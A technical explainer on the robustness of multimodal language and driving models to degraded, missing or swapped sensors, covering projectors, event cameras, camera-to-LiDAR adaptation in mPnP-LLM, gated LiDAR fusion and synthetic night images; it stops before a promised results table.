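# Robustness of multimodal language models to swapped or missing sensors

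## How a language model reads sensors, and the ways a sensor can change

A multimodal language model accepts text and other kinds of input, such as photographs, sound or laser scans. Each kind of input is called a modality. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. Developers train these models on input from a particular set of sensors, and that input can change afterwards if a lens gets dirty, a cable fails, night falls or a manufacturer fits a newer part. Researchers call this difference between training and use a modality shift. How much accuracy the model loses, and how easily developers can restore it, depends on which part of the path from sensor to answer has changed.

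### From the sensor to the answer

Suppose a driving model is asked, "Is there a car ahead?" The front camera produces a grid of pixels, which the language model cannot use. A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of images, cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers (its features). The projector, a much smaller network, converts each list into one with the length and general character of a word embedding. The language model then reads the converted squares in one sequence with the words of the question and, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the design, handles them just as it handles words. It uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token,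 and answers yes if "Yes" is the most probable.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, producing 256 tokens. A driving system has more input. *VGGDrive* (2026) encodes six camera views around the vehicle before its language model receives the instruction.

The same design works for laser scans. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) start with an object of 8,192 points, each with three coordinates and three colour values. Their encoder groups the points into 512 patches and outputs 513 lists of 384 numbers, one list per patch and one for the whole object. A three-layer projector converts these lists, and two special tokens mark where the point cloud begins and ends in the row.

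Developers usually train the projector first, on captioned pictures, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. They then train the projector and the language model together. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that what the first stage achieves is fairly crude. They got most of its benefit with 10 to 20% of the standard 558,000 captioned pictures. The projector seems to move visual features into a numerical range that the language model can work with, and the finer matching of images and language happens later.

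Not every model follows this plan. *DRIFT* (2026), a driving system, has a two-layer projector but no separate encoder for the language part, which takes its visual features from the network that plans the driving. Some of the models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* have no encoder beyond a simple step that turns image squares into embeddings. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that the projector shrinks or disappears in newer families, which are trained on all modalities from the start. Such models may have no single small part that an engineer can re-fit when a sensor changes.

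### What four sensors record

A colour camera records how much red, green and blue light reaches each pixel. It is the only one of the four sensors here that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. It also needs outside light. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of perception for autonomous vehicles, rates camera visibility as excellent by day and poor at night. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists other weaknesses, including glare, bad weather, sudden changes of lighting, dead pixels, damaged lenses and errors in the chip that turns raw readings into a picture.

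LiDAR sends out laser pulses and measures distance from their return, which gives a cloud of 3D points. Darkness hardly affects it because it supplies its own light. It doesn't detect colour, so it can locate a traffic light but can't tell whether the light is red or green. Fog and rain scatter the pulses, and absorptive surfaces absorb them. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates both cameras and LiDAR as poor in fog, so switching from one to the other in fog gains little.

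Thermal cameras record long-wave infrared radiation, which objects emit according to their temperature. An object is visible only if it contrasts with its surroundings. A pedestrian can therefore stand out in complete darkness, while a car that has been parked for hours may be hard to see because it has cooled to the temperature of the road. Ordinary window glass blocks long-wave infrared.

The event camera is the odd one out, since it takes no pictures at all. As Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Event Camera Representation Learning*, describe it, each pixel works alone and sends a report whenever its brightness has changed enough since its last report:

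|log I(now) − log I(last report)| ≥ C

Here I is the brightness and C is a fixed threshold. The report contains the pixel's position, the time to the microsecond, and a plus or minus sign for brighter or darker. Because the rule compares logarithms, it depends on the ratio between two brightness levels, so the camera can handle very dark and very bright scenes at once. *Event Camera Guided Visual Media Restoration & 3D Reconstruction* (2025) gives its dynamic range as around 140 decibels, compared with around 60 for a colour camera. By the usual convention for image sensors, these are brightness ratios of ten million to one and a thousand to one. The same rule also causes a weakness, because static regions produce few events or none, as *Asynchronous Event-Based Spectroscopy for Microsecond-Resolved Spectral Reconstruction* (2026) points out. A stopped car therefore nearly vanishes for a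 vehicle waiting behind it.

An ordinary image encoder cannot read a stream of such reports, so engineers have to convert it first. In *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?*, Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2026) divide the last 50 milliseconds into five 10-millisecond slices, count the plus and minus events separately in each, and stack the counts into a ten-channel image. This loses the exact timing within each slice. Their collection of 16 public driving datasets also suggests how unequal the supply of training data is across sensors: all 826,655 samples have a colour image, 56% have a thermal image and 21% have event data.

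### Five changes that look alike

An input is *degraded* when the usual sensor still sends data through the usual encoder, but the data contain less information or are wrong, as when low sun shines into the front camera. Possenti and colleagues wrote 94 software routines that imitate this and other kinds of faults in recorded data, each at four levels of severity.

A *missing* input is one that the model had in training but does not receive in use. For example, if one of six cameras loses its cable, the model has to answer from the other five.

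An *added* sensor gives the model a kind of data it never trained on, alongside its existing data. Iskandar and colleagues added point clouds to three existing language models by training only a projector, for 16 hours on a single graphics processor. Their version of Llama 3.1, a text-only model, correctly named 62% of the objects in a standard test, compared with 55% for PointLLM-7B, whose developers had also trained the language model. PointLLM-7B is built on an older language model, which may explain part of the difference. In a fairer comparison, with the team's own models in which they trained both the projector and the language model, projector-only training mostly did as well or better for equal computing time. These results are for single, clean objects with colour, which a real LiDAR does not supply.

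A *swapped* sensor replaces another of a different kind. For example, Huang, Yang and Gao (2023), in *Modality Plug-and-Play*, switch a driving model from camera to LiDAR after dark. Swapping the sensor changes both the encoder and the information the data can contain.

The last change is a *new encoder for the same sensor*. The camera sends the same pixels as before, but a different network turns them into features. Zeng and She (2026), in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale*, replaced the image encoder in two robot models, SmolVLA and the larger π0.5, with each of four others. They trained only one small linear projector, for 2,000 steps, and froze everything else. With its best replacement, SmolVLA predicted recorded robot movements with an error 30 to 32% higher than with its original encoder after the same training, while the error for π0.5 was 42 to 43%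 lower. An encoder that suits one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, though the two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, and no robot carried out a task in the test.

### Several ways of being missing

The line between a degraded and a missing input is somewhat blurred, because software can handle missing data in several ways. It can send a black image, which the encoder processes as usual, producing features that could also come from a photograph of a very dark night. It can skip the encoder and fill the image's positions with zeros. Or it can leave those positions out, so that the language model receives a shorter sequence containing only words. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other options, a special mask token and a "null" embedding that the model learns in training.

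Replacing a missing image with zeros can still affect the language model. A typical projector multiplies its input by trained weights and then adds trained constants. If the zeros go in before the projector, the constants remain, so the language model receives the same non-zero list of numbers in every image position. Zeros inserted after the projector reach the language model unchanged, but no word or picture gave it such an input in training.

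The choice of what replaces the real input matters, at least sometimes. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) studies a method meant to reduce invented details by contrasting a model's output on the real image with its output on a spoiled one. On one benchmark, the method scored 3.55 with zeroed features and 3.48 with a learned null embedding, but 3.22 with the real features shuffled and 3.15 with random noise. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, replaced an absent image with zeros, blank-space tokens, random numbers, or all-black or all-white pictures. Most made little difference compared with sending text alone, and some lowered accuracy.

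Another problem with black images is that a model may not treat them as a lack of evidence. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), models had to say what a video showed when all its frames were black and only the sound remained. "None of the above" was the only correct option. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, chose it about 3% of the time, and in more than 95% of trials it gave an answer based on the remaining input. General-purpose models will also describe images that nobody sent. A result for "missing images" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the experimenters removed the images.

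### Three reasons for lost accuracy

Sometimes a sensor does not capture the information the model needs. On an unlit road, a colour camera records almost nothing of a dark car with its lights off, and further training cannot recover information that is missing from the image. Another sensor can help; otherwise the model has to guess from its remaining inputs.

In other cases all the information still arrives, but the projector no longer matches the encoder. Suppose encoder A outputs (1, 0) for a car and (0, 1) for a clear road. The projector passes the two numbers on unchanged, and the language model answers "Yes" to "Is there a car?" when the first number is larger, and "No" otherwise. If an engineer then installs encoder B, which recognises cars equally well but outputs the two numbers in the opposite order, the model will answer "No" for a car and "Yes" for a clear road.

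| Scene | Encoder A outputs | Answer with A | Encoder B outputs | Answer with B, old projector | Answer with B, re-fitted projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | (1, 0) | Yes | (0, 1) | No | Yes |
| Clear road | (0, 1) | No | (1, 0) | Yes | No |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, which is worse than random guessing. A system can be wrong every time only if its input still separates cars from clear roads. A projector that turns (a, b) into (b, a) fixes the error. Two labelled scenes are enough to find this projector, and neither the encoder nor the language model has to change.

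Real encoders output hundreds of numbers, and nothing in their training fixes what each number stands for. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, ran a version of the toy example with two good image encoders. A classifier that sorts pictures into 20 classes scored 93 out of 100 on F1, a measure of correct classification, with the encoder it had trained on. With the other encoder's features it scored 6, about what guessing would give. The team then described every picture by its similarity to a fixed set of reference pictures. In the toy example, this could mean measuring how similar each picture is to a particular photograph of a car, which would give the same result for A and B. A classifier trained on such descriptions scored 81 after the encoders were swapped. This remedy differs from re-fitting a projector,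 but it shows that the other encoder's features already contained most of the information. On a harder test with 1,000 classes, the score rose only from 0.07 to 45, so real encoders must differ by more than the order of their numbers.

The exchange was a *zero-shot* test, meaning a test under new conditions without any training on them. Training the model again after a change is called re-adaptation, and the common form that needs the least computation is re-fitting the projector. The next step up is usually *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a layer's table of weights W and adds to it the product of two thin tables, B times A. Training changes only B and A. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a thickness ("rank") of 8, that makes about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Zeng and She added LoRA of rank 8 inside the new encoders and cut the error by a further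 9 to 22% in four comparisons. LoRA can also weaken abilities the model already had. When Iskandar and colleagues applied it to the language model while adding point clouds, some of the model's earlier abilities in language, vision and spatial reasoning got worse.

The third reason is that the model learned to depend on the input it has lost. The remaining inputs may well contain the answer, but the model uses them poorly. To distinguish this from lost information, Sui and colleagues compare the model with one trained only on the remaining inputs. If the second model does better, the first failed to use some of the information in those inputs. The second model did better in nearly every combination of model and dataset they tried.

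Kim and colleagues tested how the form of the input affects LLaVA-1.5, a VLM. It answered 88% of a set of questions about pictures correctly, but only 72% when they replaced each picture with a detailed written description. When they had an image generator draw a new picture from each description, LLaVA's score rose to 84%. The generator had seen only the description, so the drawing could hold no extra facts about the original scene, and about three quarters of the loss must have come from the form of the input. The same team gave LLaVA text-only exam questions, and it got 40% right, while Vicuna, the language model it was built on, got 54%. A newer pair from the Qwen family showed a much smaller gap, 81% against 83%, so the strength of the effect varies between models.

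One countermeasure is *modality dropout*, in which developers hide whole inputs at random during training so that the model has to work without them. Montello and colleagues use a similar method. They show their network a small random selection of image patches, in proportions that vary from sensor to sensor, and train it to reconstruct the rest. But they always keep at least one patch from each sensor present in the sample, so they never hide a sensor completely.

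Besides accuracy, a driver or a safety system needs to know a model's *calibration*, which is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this error rose from 0.09 with the original pictures to 0.25 with descriptions, mostly because the model's confidence stayed high while its accuracy fell. A standard correction, which rescales all confidences by a single fitted number, reduced the error on the exam questions from 0.42 to about 0.10. Accuracy stayed at 40% because rescaling doesn't change which answers the model chooses.

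## Switching a driving model from camera to LiDAR at night

Retraining a projector changes few weights but can take a lot of computation, because the projector sits at the bottom of the language model and the training signal has to travel back through every layer to reach it. Huang and colleagues designed mPnP-LLM to shorten that path so that a vehicle's onboard computer could do the retraining. In their example, a driving model answers questions about the surrounding traffic from six camera views. After dark, the system replaces the camera encoder with a LiDAR encoder and trains the new connection on a few hundred examples.

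### Connecting a sensor near the top of the model

A language model is a stack of blocks. OPT-1.3B, the 2022 Meta model that the main figures below come from, has 24. In each block, an attention step gives every token information from other tokens. The receiving token has a list of numbers called its query, and each token it can draw on has two lists, a key and a value. The block computes a score for each key, which is high when the key and the query point the same way. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results, called attention weights, add up to 1. The receiving token gets the average of the values under these weights.

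mPnP-LLM connects the encoder's features to only the last N blocks of the language model, whereas the usual design feeds image features into the first block with the words and passes both through every block. Two small trained networks, the key aligner and the value aligner, turn each feature vector into a key and a value of the size the language model uses. Each of the last N blocks appends these to the keys and values of the words. With N = 13, the connections begin at block 12 of 24, and from there on the word "trucks" in a question can draw on the laser scan in the same way as it draws on the word "parked" before it. The features have no queries, so they take in no information from the words or from each other, and the blocks do not process them further.

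Each connection also has a trainable weight, α, which multiplies the keys and values before the block uses them. Training can raise α in blocks where the sensor helps and lower it where the sensor interferes. LoRA adjusts the connected blocks because they have not processed keys from outside the text before. The blocks below the lowest connection stay unchanged. Engineers can choose N to fit their available computing time.

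Huang and colleagues argue that the lower blocks are a poor place to bring in a sensor, because the model's representation of the text is still too superficial there to match the details of a picture or scan. *Platonic Grounding for Efficient Multimodal Language Models* (Choraria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design, DeepInsert, which puts the tokens of other modalities into the middle layers of a language model. Choraria, Wu and colleagues found that skipping the early layers did not lower performance.

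The mPnP-LLM paper compares its method with earlier ones, including PromptFuse and eP-ALM. PromptFuse freezes both the encoder and the language model and trains only a few extra vectors at the language model's input. eP-ALM feeds the encoder's summary of a picture into some of the language model's later layers through connections fixed in advance. With equal computing budgets, mPnP-LLM was up to 4% more accurate than the best existing scheme.

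### What the late connection saves

For each training example, a forward pass computes an answer, and a backward pass works back from the error to find how each trainable weight should change. The backward pass can stop once it reaches the earliest trainable weight. If that weight is in a projector at the input, the pass has to cross all L blocks, even if they are all frozen. With mPnP-LLM, it crosses only the last N blocks, which shortens it by a factor of about L/N, or about 1.85 for L = 24 and N = 13.

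The forward pass still runs through every block. Suppose that each block takes one unit of computation in either direction. Training a projector at the input then takes 24 + 24 = 48 units per example, and mPnP-LLM takes 24 + 13 = 37, which is 23% less. Huang and colleagues measured similar savings with several language models, 20 to 37% of the training computation.

The team reports a much larger saving, up to 3.7 times less computation. The factor L/N cannot explain it, because under the same rough count even a connection to the last block alone would only about halve the total. Much of the rest presumably comes from the sensor features, which in the usual design pass through every block as extra tokens. A single picture adds hundreds of these tokens, while the question may have only 20. The choice of baseline matters too, since training all the weights of a model takes more computation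 than training a projector. The team also measured up to 30% lower memory use during training.

The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how quickly a model can learn to use a new sensor. Yu (2024), in *LLMs Can Evolve Continually on Modality for X-Modal Reasoning*, presents PathWeave, a method for teaching a language model images, video, audio, depth and point clouds one after another. PathWeave performs about as well as leading multimodal models while training 98.73% fewer parameters. This reduces the storage needed for each new sensor, but training may still be slow because even a few trainable weights in an early layer require a backward pass through the whole model.

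### A weight of zero still takes up attention

Given how attention is computed, an α of zero does not quite remove the input from a block, although Huang and colleagues treat it as doing so.

When α is zero, every key from the sensor becomes a list of zeros. The score of any query with such a key is 0, and the exponential of 0 is 1. Each sensor feature therefore adds 1 to the sum by which the block divides, although its value, also zero, contributes nothing to the average. Write T for the sum of the exponentials over the text tokens and m for the number of sensor features. The share of attention that stays on the text is then

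T / (T + m)

If the sensor features were actually removed, the text would get all of the attention. With 20 text tokens and 100 sensor features, all with a score of 0, T (the sum of the exponentials of the text scores) is 20, and the text gets 20/120 of the attention, or one sixth. If the text tokens have a score of 3 instead, T is about 402 and the text gets 80%.

The proportions among the words do not change, so the token gathers the same mixture of information, but at one sixth of its normal strength. The block adds this mixture to what the token already carries, so the weaker mixture has less influence on the result. The effect also varies along the sentence, because a word near the beginning has few earlier words to draw on and its T is small.

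It is hard to say how much harm this does in practice. LoRA can adjust the connected blocks during training and may well make up for the weaker signal. The problem is more serious if someone trains the model with two sensors and later disconnects one by setting α to zero by hand, because nothing has adjusted to the dilution. It is safer to leave out the disconnected sensor's keys and values, or to set their scores to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0.

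### A test in artificial darkness

The test data come from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, and from nuScenes-QA, which adds questions and answers. *NuScenes-QA-mini Dataset*, the team's description of its data, lists six camera pictures, a laser scan, a question and an answer for each sample. Some questions take several steps. In one, the model has to find the direction of a construction vehicle and then count the parked trucks in that direction.

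The original benchmark lets a model pick from a fixed list of answers. Huang and colleagues made the task harder by having the model write its own answer, which counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

Street lamps light most of the night scenes in nuScenes quite well, so the team cut the brightness of the night images by 80% and then blurred them with a radius of 7. They left the daytime images and all the LiDAR scans unchanged. The daytime data had 2,229 training samples and 2,229 test samples, and the night data had 659 of each.

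Huang and colleagues first train the model with cameras on daytime samples, then test it by day and, zero-shot, by night. Next, they either replace the cameras with LiDAR or add LiDAR to them, and train again on night samples. They also published code for this sequence. The LiDAR encoder, RangeViT, processes each scan after software has flattened it into an image-like grid. The figures below are for OPT-1.3B with the sensor connected to the last 16 blocks.

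| Conditions | Sensor | Training on night samples | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Cameras | No | 50.3% |
| Night | Cameras | No | 43.4% |
| Night | LiDAR | Yes | 46.9% |
| Night | Cameras and LiDAR | Yes | 41.7% |

Performance drops by 6.9 percentage points from day to night, and switching to LiDAR recovers about half of that. The night model that uses both cameras and LiDAR performs worst, even though it receives all the inputs of the other two night models. Attention dilution may contribute, since features from the dark images compete with the LiDAR features for attention even when they carry little information. A simpler explanation is that 659 examples are too few to teach the model to use two sensors at once.

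Full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights, scored 3.5% after the switch to LiDAR. Many of the questions need only a yes or a no, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably do better. The low score therefore can't be a measure of what LiDAR shows at night. More likely, the training damaged the model's ability to write answers in the expected form, and exact matching gives no credit for answers in any other form. The result does suggest that training 1.3 billion weights on a few hundred examples is risky. But it is a weak baseline, so a large lead over it means little.

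### How much of the gain comes from LiDAR

The gain of 3.5 points amounts to 23 of 659 questions. With that many questions and an accuracy near 45%, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Because both models answered the same questions, the uncertainty of the difference depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, and the gain would be 1.6 standard errors, which is only suggestive. According to the code page, accuracy may also vary a little from run to run because the dataset is small.

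Even these error estimates are probably too small, because they treat the questions as independent. The mini version of nuScenes contains only ten scenes of about 20 seconds each, so hundreds of night questions must concern the same few streets and parked vehicles. The training and test sets are also equal in size, both by day and by night, which suggests that the team pooled the questions and split them in half. If so, the model may have trained on questions about the same scenes it was tested on.

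The comparison changes both the sensor and the training data, because the LiDAR model had trained on 659 night samples and the camera model on none. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning which answers are common at night, or from knowing these particular streets. The main results do not include the obvious control, a camera model trained on the same night samples. If that model also reached 47%, there would be no case for switching the sensor. The model with both sensors also trained on night samples, yet it scored below the camera model that had not, which is some evidence against this explanation. But it had a harder learning problem, so its result can't replace the missing control.

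The 6.9-point loss in artificial darkness may have less to do with the dimming than with the blur, which by design did not affect the LiDAR. Cutting a picture's brightness by 80% is largely reversible, because about 51 of the usual 256 brightness levels remain and multiplying by five restores the original apart from some coarseness. Blur, however, permanently removes small details. Real cameras at night suffer mainly from noise, and from motion blur if the exposure is long, whereas a uniform blur over the whole picture looks more like a lens out of focus.

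The loss is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the day and night questions come from different scenes, so the loss may also reflect night questions being harder or easier. Testing the camera model on the original night pictures, before the team darkened them, would separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the processing.

These results come from a small 2022 language model joined to separately trained encoders. Newer models learn from images and text together from the start and answer such questions far better. Their performance may drop less in the dark, or they may depend more on the camera.

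### Thirty-five minutes on the vehicle's computer

Adaptation with mPnP-LLM took up to 35 minutes on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles. At middle latitudes, it gets fully dark roughly half an hour after sunset, so a vehicle that began retraining at sunset would finish at about the time it needed the adapted model. A vehicle that began retraining as it entered a tunnel would finish far too late. The experiment also assumes that the change in light has already been detected and LiDAR chosen.

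A more basic difficulty is getting labelled training examples. The night samples have correct answers because people labelled the objects in the recorded scenes. A vehicle on an unfamiliar dark road has no such labels. Its developers could load labelled night samples before it leaves the factory, but they could just as well train the model there and load the finished weights. Retraining on board makes sense mainly when the sensor is new to the manufacturer too, or when conditions differ from anything in the prepared data, and these are the cases where labels are hardest to get.

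Huang and colleagues published a later version at the mobile computing conference MobiCom 2025. Its title now includes "Runtime Modality Adaptation in LLM-Driven Autonomous Mobile Systems", and Xiangyu Yin and Heng Huang have replaced Boyuan Yang as co-authors with Kai Huang and Wei Gao. The main savings are the same as in 2023, with 3.7 times less computation and 30% less memory than the best baselines. In the abstract, they no longer mention the accuracy gain of up to 4% and instead emphasise that a few hundred training samples are enough and that adaptation takes a few minutes on weak devices. A few minutes would be a clear improvement on 35 but still too slow for a car entering a tunnel, and the time depends heavily on the size of the model and how many blocks the engineers connect.

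### Keeping the adapted versions in memory

*t-READi* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) avoids the wait by training in advance. It addresses the same practical problem in perception networks, which find and label objects around the vehicle. These networks contain no language model, so *t-READi*'s accuracy figures are not comparable with those above.

The simplest solution would be to train a separate network for every condition and load the right one when needed. Hu and colleagues found that loading a network from disk raised prediction time by up to 40%, and that each additional network took 160 MB. For comparison, they cite a median reaction time of 370 milliseconds for drivers on city streets, which leaves little room for delay. Keeping all the networks in working memory would remove the loading delay, but a vehicle has limited memory (they give 8 GB for a Tesla Model 3) and needs it for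 other programs too.

t-READi therefore stores one full network and a set of small changes to it. The team looked for the parameters that are most sensitive to changes in the sensor data and trained only those, leaving the rest alone. They adjust the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range, as well as the final layers that produce the output. They also add LoRA-style low-rank tables, and they extended these from attention layers to the other kinds of layer that perception networks use. When conditions change, say because it starts to rain, the system exchanges one set of changes for another.

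To handle complete sensor failure, Hu and colleagues use contrastive learning. During training, the network processes the same scene with and without one of the sensors, and learns to make its internal representation of the incomplete input resemble that of the complete one. The later layers then receive similar input when the sensor is missing. Their own test of BEVFusion, a network that combines cameras and LiDAR, showed the need for this. When they replaced the camera data with zeros, its performance on nuScenes fell by more than 15%. Losing LiDAR reduced performance more, because it removed most of the information about distance.

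Compared with existing approaches, t-READi raised average accuracy by more than 6% and cut prediction time almost fifteenfold, with at most 5% more memory. The speedup is so large partly because some of the alternatives reload whole networks, which few engineers would do in a vehicle. Still, t-READi seems more sensible for switching between day and night, because both conditions are known years ahead and the model doesn't have to learn anything at dusk.

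Hu and colleagues also raise a problem for mPnP-LLM. Manufacturers usually compile a vehicle's networks into low-level code for one fixed architecture, which makes it largely impossible to change the structure while the vehicle is driving. Some of the weights could still be exchanged, at least in principle, but connecting a new encoder to a different number of blocks would require recompiling unless the engineers had built in all the possible connections from the start.

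There can be only a limited number of prepared versions, but weather, light and speed vary continuously. A vehicle will often encounter conditions that fall between two versions or outside all of them.

### Letting LiDAR in gradually

Another way to avoid switching is to give the model both sensors all the time, but this lowered accuracy in the mPnP-LLM experiment. Wei, Luo and colleagues (2025) had the same problem and found a way around it in *Spatial-aware Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*. Their model, LVLDrive, developed at the driverless-car company Motional and the University of Amsterdam, adds LiDAR to OmniDrive-Agent, a driving model trained only on images and text.

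OmniDrive-Agent's projector is a Q-Former, in which a fixed number of trained queries use attention to gather information from all the image features and pass the results to the language model. This suits LiDAR because the language model receives the same number of tokens even though the number of features varies from scan to scan. But the queries had been trained only on image features. When the team simply placed LiDAR features beside the image features, training became unstable and the model ended up worse.

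Their remedy is a gate that starts closed. The Q-Former computes the attention weights for the image features and for the LiDAR features separately, so that each set adds up to 1, and then combines the two results:

output = image result + tanh(g) × LiDAR result

A final linear layer follows. The trainable number g starts at 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did without LiDAR. Here a weight of zero does remove the input, because the LiDAR features are not in the sum that normalizes attention over the image features. In the first training step, only g can learn from the LiDAR path, because the gate multiplies the gradients of everything behind it by zero. Once g moves away from 0, the rest of the path begins to learn too, and its influence can grow as it becomes useful.

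The comparison below shows how much the connection matters. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would hit something. The last column is the average overlap between the model's estimate of an object's position and size and the true values, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Sensors | Connection | Collision rate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Own Q-Former | 0.33% | 0.18 |
| LiDAR | Own Q-Former | 0.39% | 0.17 |
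| Both | Two Q-Formers | 0.29% | 0.19 |
| Both | Shared Q-Former, no gate | 0.40% | 0.17 |
| Both | Shared Q-Former, one gate | 0.30% | 0.21 |
| Both | Shared Q-Former, several gates | 0.28% | 0.21 |

Adding LiDAR without a gate raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.40%. With a separate gate for each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer), the rate fell to 0.28%. A second sensor also made results worse in mPnP-LLM, and these figures suggest that the way the sensors were connected was the cause there too.

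But these differences are tiny in absolute terms. The nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so the drop from 0.40% to 0.28% is roughly seven frames. The complete design's collision rate also varies between 0.25% and 0.28% within the paper, though the training settings may have differed. The overlap scores are based on many more cases. *Spatial-aware Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the supplement to the team's later workshop paper, lists 20,258 objects across four distance ranges. A rise from 0.17 to 0.21 on that many objects is unlikely to be chance, though 0.21 is still a poor overlap.

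Another weakness of the planning test is that a model can do well while making little use of its view of the road. The test is open-loop, meaning that the vehicle never follows the model's plan. The model plans the next three seconds from recorded data, and software compares the plan with what the human driver did. Wei and colleagues also tested Ego-MLP, a simple network that knows how its own vehicle is moving but has no view of the road. Its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the true ones, against 0.29 metres for LVLDrive, and its collision rate was 0.37%, against 0.25%. The test can therefore reveal only a little about the value of a sensor.

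LVLDrive did not learn to use LiDAR from a gate alone. When Wei and colleagues trained it only on OmniDrive's existing general questions about the scene, its collision rate was 0.39%, and it never described an object's position and size completely enough for software to reconstruct a box. Adding questions about exact positions, sizes and distances lowered the collision rate to 0.27% and raised the box overlap from 0 to 0.22. For some of these questions, the team masked the object in the camera image so that the model could answer only from the laser scan. This masking is a local form of modality dropout and probably the part of the work most relevant to driving at night. Although nuScenes contains night scenes, the team did not report separate results for them or test the model with the cameras dark.

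LVLDrive also takes far more computation to train than mPnP-LLM. Training took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, or 240 processor-hours, because it included the image and LiDAR encoders and the Q-Former as well as LoRA additions in the language model. Nobody would do that much training in a vehicle. A manufacturer would train the model once for a whole fleet, and the vehicles would not need to switch sensors at dusk.

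### Attaching an encoder from a few examples

Adding a new sensor requires data, even if it is done only once per fleet. Wei and colleagues say the main limit on their work was the shortage of laser scans paired with text, which they got around by generating questions automatically from the human labels in nuScenes. *Adapting LLMs to Any Sort of Data* reports that connecting a new kind of data to a language model typically takes thousands to millions of paired examples. mPnP-LLM used only 659 night samples, which may be one reason for its modest accuracy.

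A recent method called SEMI (Sample-Efficient Modality Integration) is designed to reduce the number of samples needed even further. Re-fitting a projector normally starts from scratch, but SEMI is meant to reuse what earlier connections between encoders and the language model have in common. All encoders share one projector, and a second network, called a hypernetwork, generates adjustments to it. The hypernetwork is trained on plentiful kinds of data, namely text, speech, other audio and video. When a new encoder is added, the hypernetwork takes a few samples from it and produces a suitable adjustment.

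In the toy example with encoders A and B, two labelled scenes were enough to repair the projector. With hundreds of numbers instead of two, there are too many possible projectors for a few examples to determine the right one. A hypernetwork trained on many successful connections can rule out most of them before it receives the new samples.

SEMI's applications include pictures of galaxies and satellite images. A driving scene is more demanding because the model must track dozens of objects and their positions at once. It is unclear whether a language model could learn from a few laser scans to count the parked trucks behind a construction vehicle. LVLDrive needed targeted training before it could state the position and size of a single car, even though its LiDAR encoder had already trained on the same kind of scenes.

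## Keeping the camera pathway in the dark with synthetic images or event cameras

Training a driving model to read laser scans requires labelled scans, which are scarce, but vision-language models have already trained on huge numbers of photographs. *DepthVision* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns the laser scan into a synthetic photograph and leaves the model unchanged. Other teams add an event camera, which still responds to moving edges when an ordinary camera records little but noise. They try to connect it without changing how the model handles normal images.

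### Painting a daytime street from a laser scan

DepthVision first calculates where each laser point would appear in the front camera's picture. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead falls in the pixel column

u = f × X / Z + c

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and c is the column at the centre of the picture. The same rule, applied to height, gives the row. If two points fall on one pixel, the nearer one counts, since it would hide the other. This produces a map of distances with many gaps, and the software fills each empty pixel with the distance of the nearest filled one.

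A generative adversarial network (GAN) then turns the distance map into a colour picture. It consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces the picture, and the discriminator classifies patches of 70 by 70 pixels as real or generated. The generator learns to produce patches that the discriminator classifies as real. Its training also includes a penalty, with a weight of 100, for differences in colour from the photograph that the camera took at the same moment. A small third network corrects the result in three rounds.

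Kirchner and colleagues trained the GAN only on photographs with an average brightness above 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It therefore generates an image of how the street might look in daylight, even from a scan made at midnight.

The last step blends this picture with the real one according to the real picture's average brightness, L:

α = (L − 0.15) / (0.35 − 0.15)

blended picture = α × camera picture + (1 − α) × generated picture

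The system uses only the generated picture below a brightness of 0.15 and only the camera picture above 0.35. At 0.20, the camera picture's weight, α, is 0.25. In a second version, the system computes α separately for each pixel, which keeps the bright parts of a night photograph and replaces the dark ones.

The language model needs no retraining because all of this happens before its image encoder. The encoder receives an ordinary colour picture and produces the kind of features that the projector was trained to convert. The drawings that Kim and colleagues generated helped LLaVA in a similar way.

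### Six or seven more correct answers

The main test has 400 questions about daytime and nighttime front-camera images from nuScenes. Kirchner and colleagues tested two VLMs on them, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6, neither of which was trained for the task. The "safety-critical" questions ask how many objects in the scene are dangerous, for example because a vehicle is very close. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at night.

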